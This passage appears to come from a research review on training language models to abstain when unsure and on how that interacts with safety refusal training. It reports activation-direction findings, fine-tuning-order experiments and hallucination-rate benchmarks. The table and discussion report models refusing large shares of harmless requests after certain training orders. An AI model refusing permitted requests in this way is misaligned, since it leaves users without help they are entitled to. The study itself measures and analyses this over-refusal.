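Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and this can interfere with abstention training. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal, using 213 sets of four similar prompts. In each set, one prompt is a question about something invented or impossible to verify, and another is a request that the model should refuse for safety or privacy reasons. The other two are close variants that the model should answer.

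For each of the two reasons to decline, the researchers computed a direction by subtracting the model's internal activations on answerable prompts from those on the matching declined prompts and averaging the differences. In the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models. Adding either direction to the activations generally made the models decline prompts they would otherwise answer, although the effect was weak in some models.

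The overlap was uneven. A simple classifier trained to separate harmful requests from their harmless variants also separated the "I don't know" prompts from their own variants, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on the "I don't know" prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the harmful ones, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to decline forms first, and the reason for it forms in the model's last few layers.

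These results apply more to unanswerable questions than to forgotten facts, because the "I don't know" prompts are mostly about things that don't exist. The researchers also kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, which excludes the uncertain cases near the knowledge boundary.

For this analysis, they fine-tuned three models on both kinds of refusal, in different orders. They used CRaFT's labels for "I don't know" and a safety dataset that teaches models to refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones that look similar. The last column of the table shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

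| Model and order of training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 62.9% | 65.5% | 63.1% | 19.8% | 26.4% |
| "I don't know", then safety | 61.8% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 12.0% | 15.2% |
| Safety, then "I don't know" | 46.6% | 35.3% | 42.2% | 8.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 69.0% | 62.6% | 45.3% | 30.3% | 35.3% |
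| "I don't know", then safety | 70.5% | 70.1% | 44.8% | 11.6% | 18.2% |
| Safety, then "I don't know" | 61.5% | 60.2% | 41.1% | 15.3% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 71.2% | 47.6% | 68.2% | 19.6% | 82.8% |
| "I don't know", then safety | 69.6% | 51.8% | 67.5% | 8.8% | 32.4% |
| Safety, then "I don't know" | 60.3% | 45.3% | 43.6% | 11.5% | 84.2% |

Starting with safety training reduced general ability in all three models. Llama lost 16 points on the MMLU exam and 30 points on school math. Son and colleagues think safety training broadly suppresses answers before the models can learn to be more selective from the "I don't know" labels.

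The other runs suggest a simpler explanation, that the last stage matters most. After safety training alone, Llama refused 12.4% of the harmless requests, and adding the "I don't know" labels raised this to 74.8%. Those labels alone also lowered its math score from 65.5% to 42.3%. When safety training came last, its many examples of requests that should be answered may have undone the excess caution, much as Jain and colleagues' answerable look-alikes did.

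With that order, Qwen and Gemma's share of correct answers on TriviaQA was less than one point below the original models', and they made fewer than half as many errors. Abstention labels can therefore cause very little loss of correct answers when later training corrects their side effects. All of this training was supervised, so the results don't show whether the order would matter with a ternary reward.

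### What current frontier models do

The largest models in controlled comparisons of labels and rewards have 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter model, but only with TruthRL, not with abstention labels. For the largest commercial models, the only evidence is test scores.

Pan and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter Llama with three commercial models on small samples from AbstentionBench. The Llama's average F1 over six datasets was 80.5, higher than GPT-5.2 (78.0) and Gemini 3 (77.8) but lower than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (82.1). That ranking depends on one dataset, which counts a question as unanswerable if the answer changed after the training cutoff of the models in the original 2025 study. Newer models may know the new answer. Without that dataset, Gemini 3 leads with 86.8 and the Llama comes last with 82.9, slightly behind Claude and GPT-5.2.

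*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a better test of missing knowledge. The original version has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, medicine and software. The models have no search tool and are prompted to answer only if they are confident. The benchmark uses the same truthfulness score as the earlier comparisons, with a partly correct answer counting as zero, like an abstention.

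Jackson and colleagues also report a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. GPT-5, for instance, answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so its error rate, the share of all questions it answered wrongly, was about 49%.

The next table shows how the leading scores have changed. Except for GPT-5's hallucination rate, the values in the last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from published accuracy and scores. GPT-5's score is also calculated.

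| Model | Version of the test | Score | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | −10 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 5 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 16 | 56% | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Original | 33 | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 43 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

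The two Gemini 3 models are the most informative pair. According to Artificial Analysis, their accuracy differed by only one point, but the newer model's share of wrong answers was about 18 points lower and its score was twice as high. Similarly, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September 2026 that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without a loss of accuracy. Frontier models can therefore learn to abstain much more while keeping their correct answers, as small models did on mathematics with a moderate error penalty.

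Anthropic's recent gains have come more from greater knowledge than from fewer hallucinations. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed Claude Fable 5's record score in June to its accuracy and not to a low hallucination rate. Claude Opus 5 even became more inclined to guess. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the model scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

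Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, drops questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, but it fails to answer roughly one question in five correctly, and it gives a wrong answer to more than half of those. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a hallucination rate of 4%. It can't have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, because a higher share would have put its score among the top three.

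The better choice between these two models depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon gets 60% of the questions right and therefore about 1.6% wrong. Fable 5.2 would score higher at an error penalty of 1, but Gemini would score higher at penalties above about 1.8.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by abstaining on nearly everything, so the rate means little without accuracy. On the current version, a model with 1.7 billion parameters has the third-lowest rate, and on an earlier version Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for a model with about a billion. Still, Gemini's result shows that at least one leading model now follows an instruction to abstain when unsure, which the eleven models Mohamadi and colleagues tested in 2025 rarely did.

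These scores aren't enough to identify the training method, because abstention labels, a ternary reward or a hidden confidence threshold could each reduce errors while accuracy stays level. The paper by Kalai and colleagues sets out OpenAI's reasoning and recommends changing how benchmarks score abstentions, but it doesn't describe how the company trained GPT-5 or its successors.
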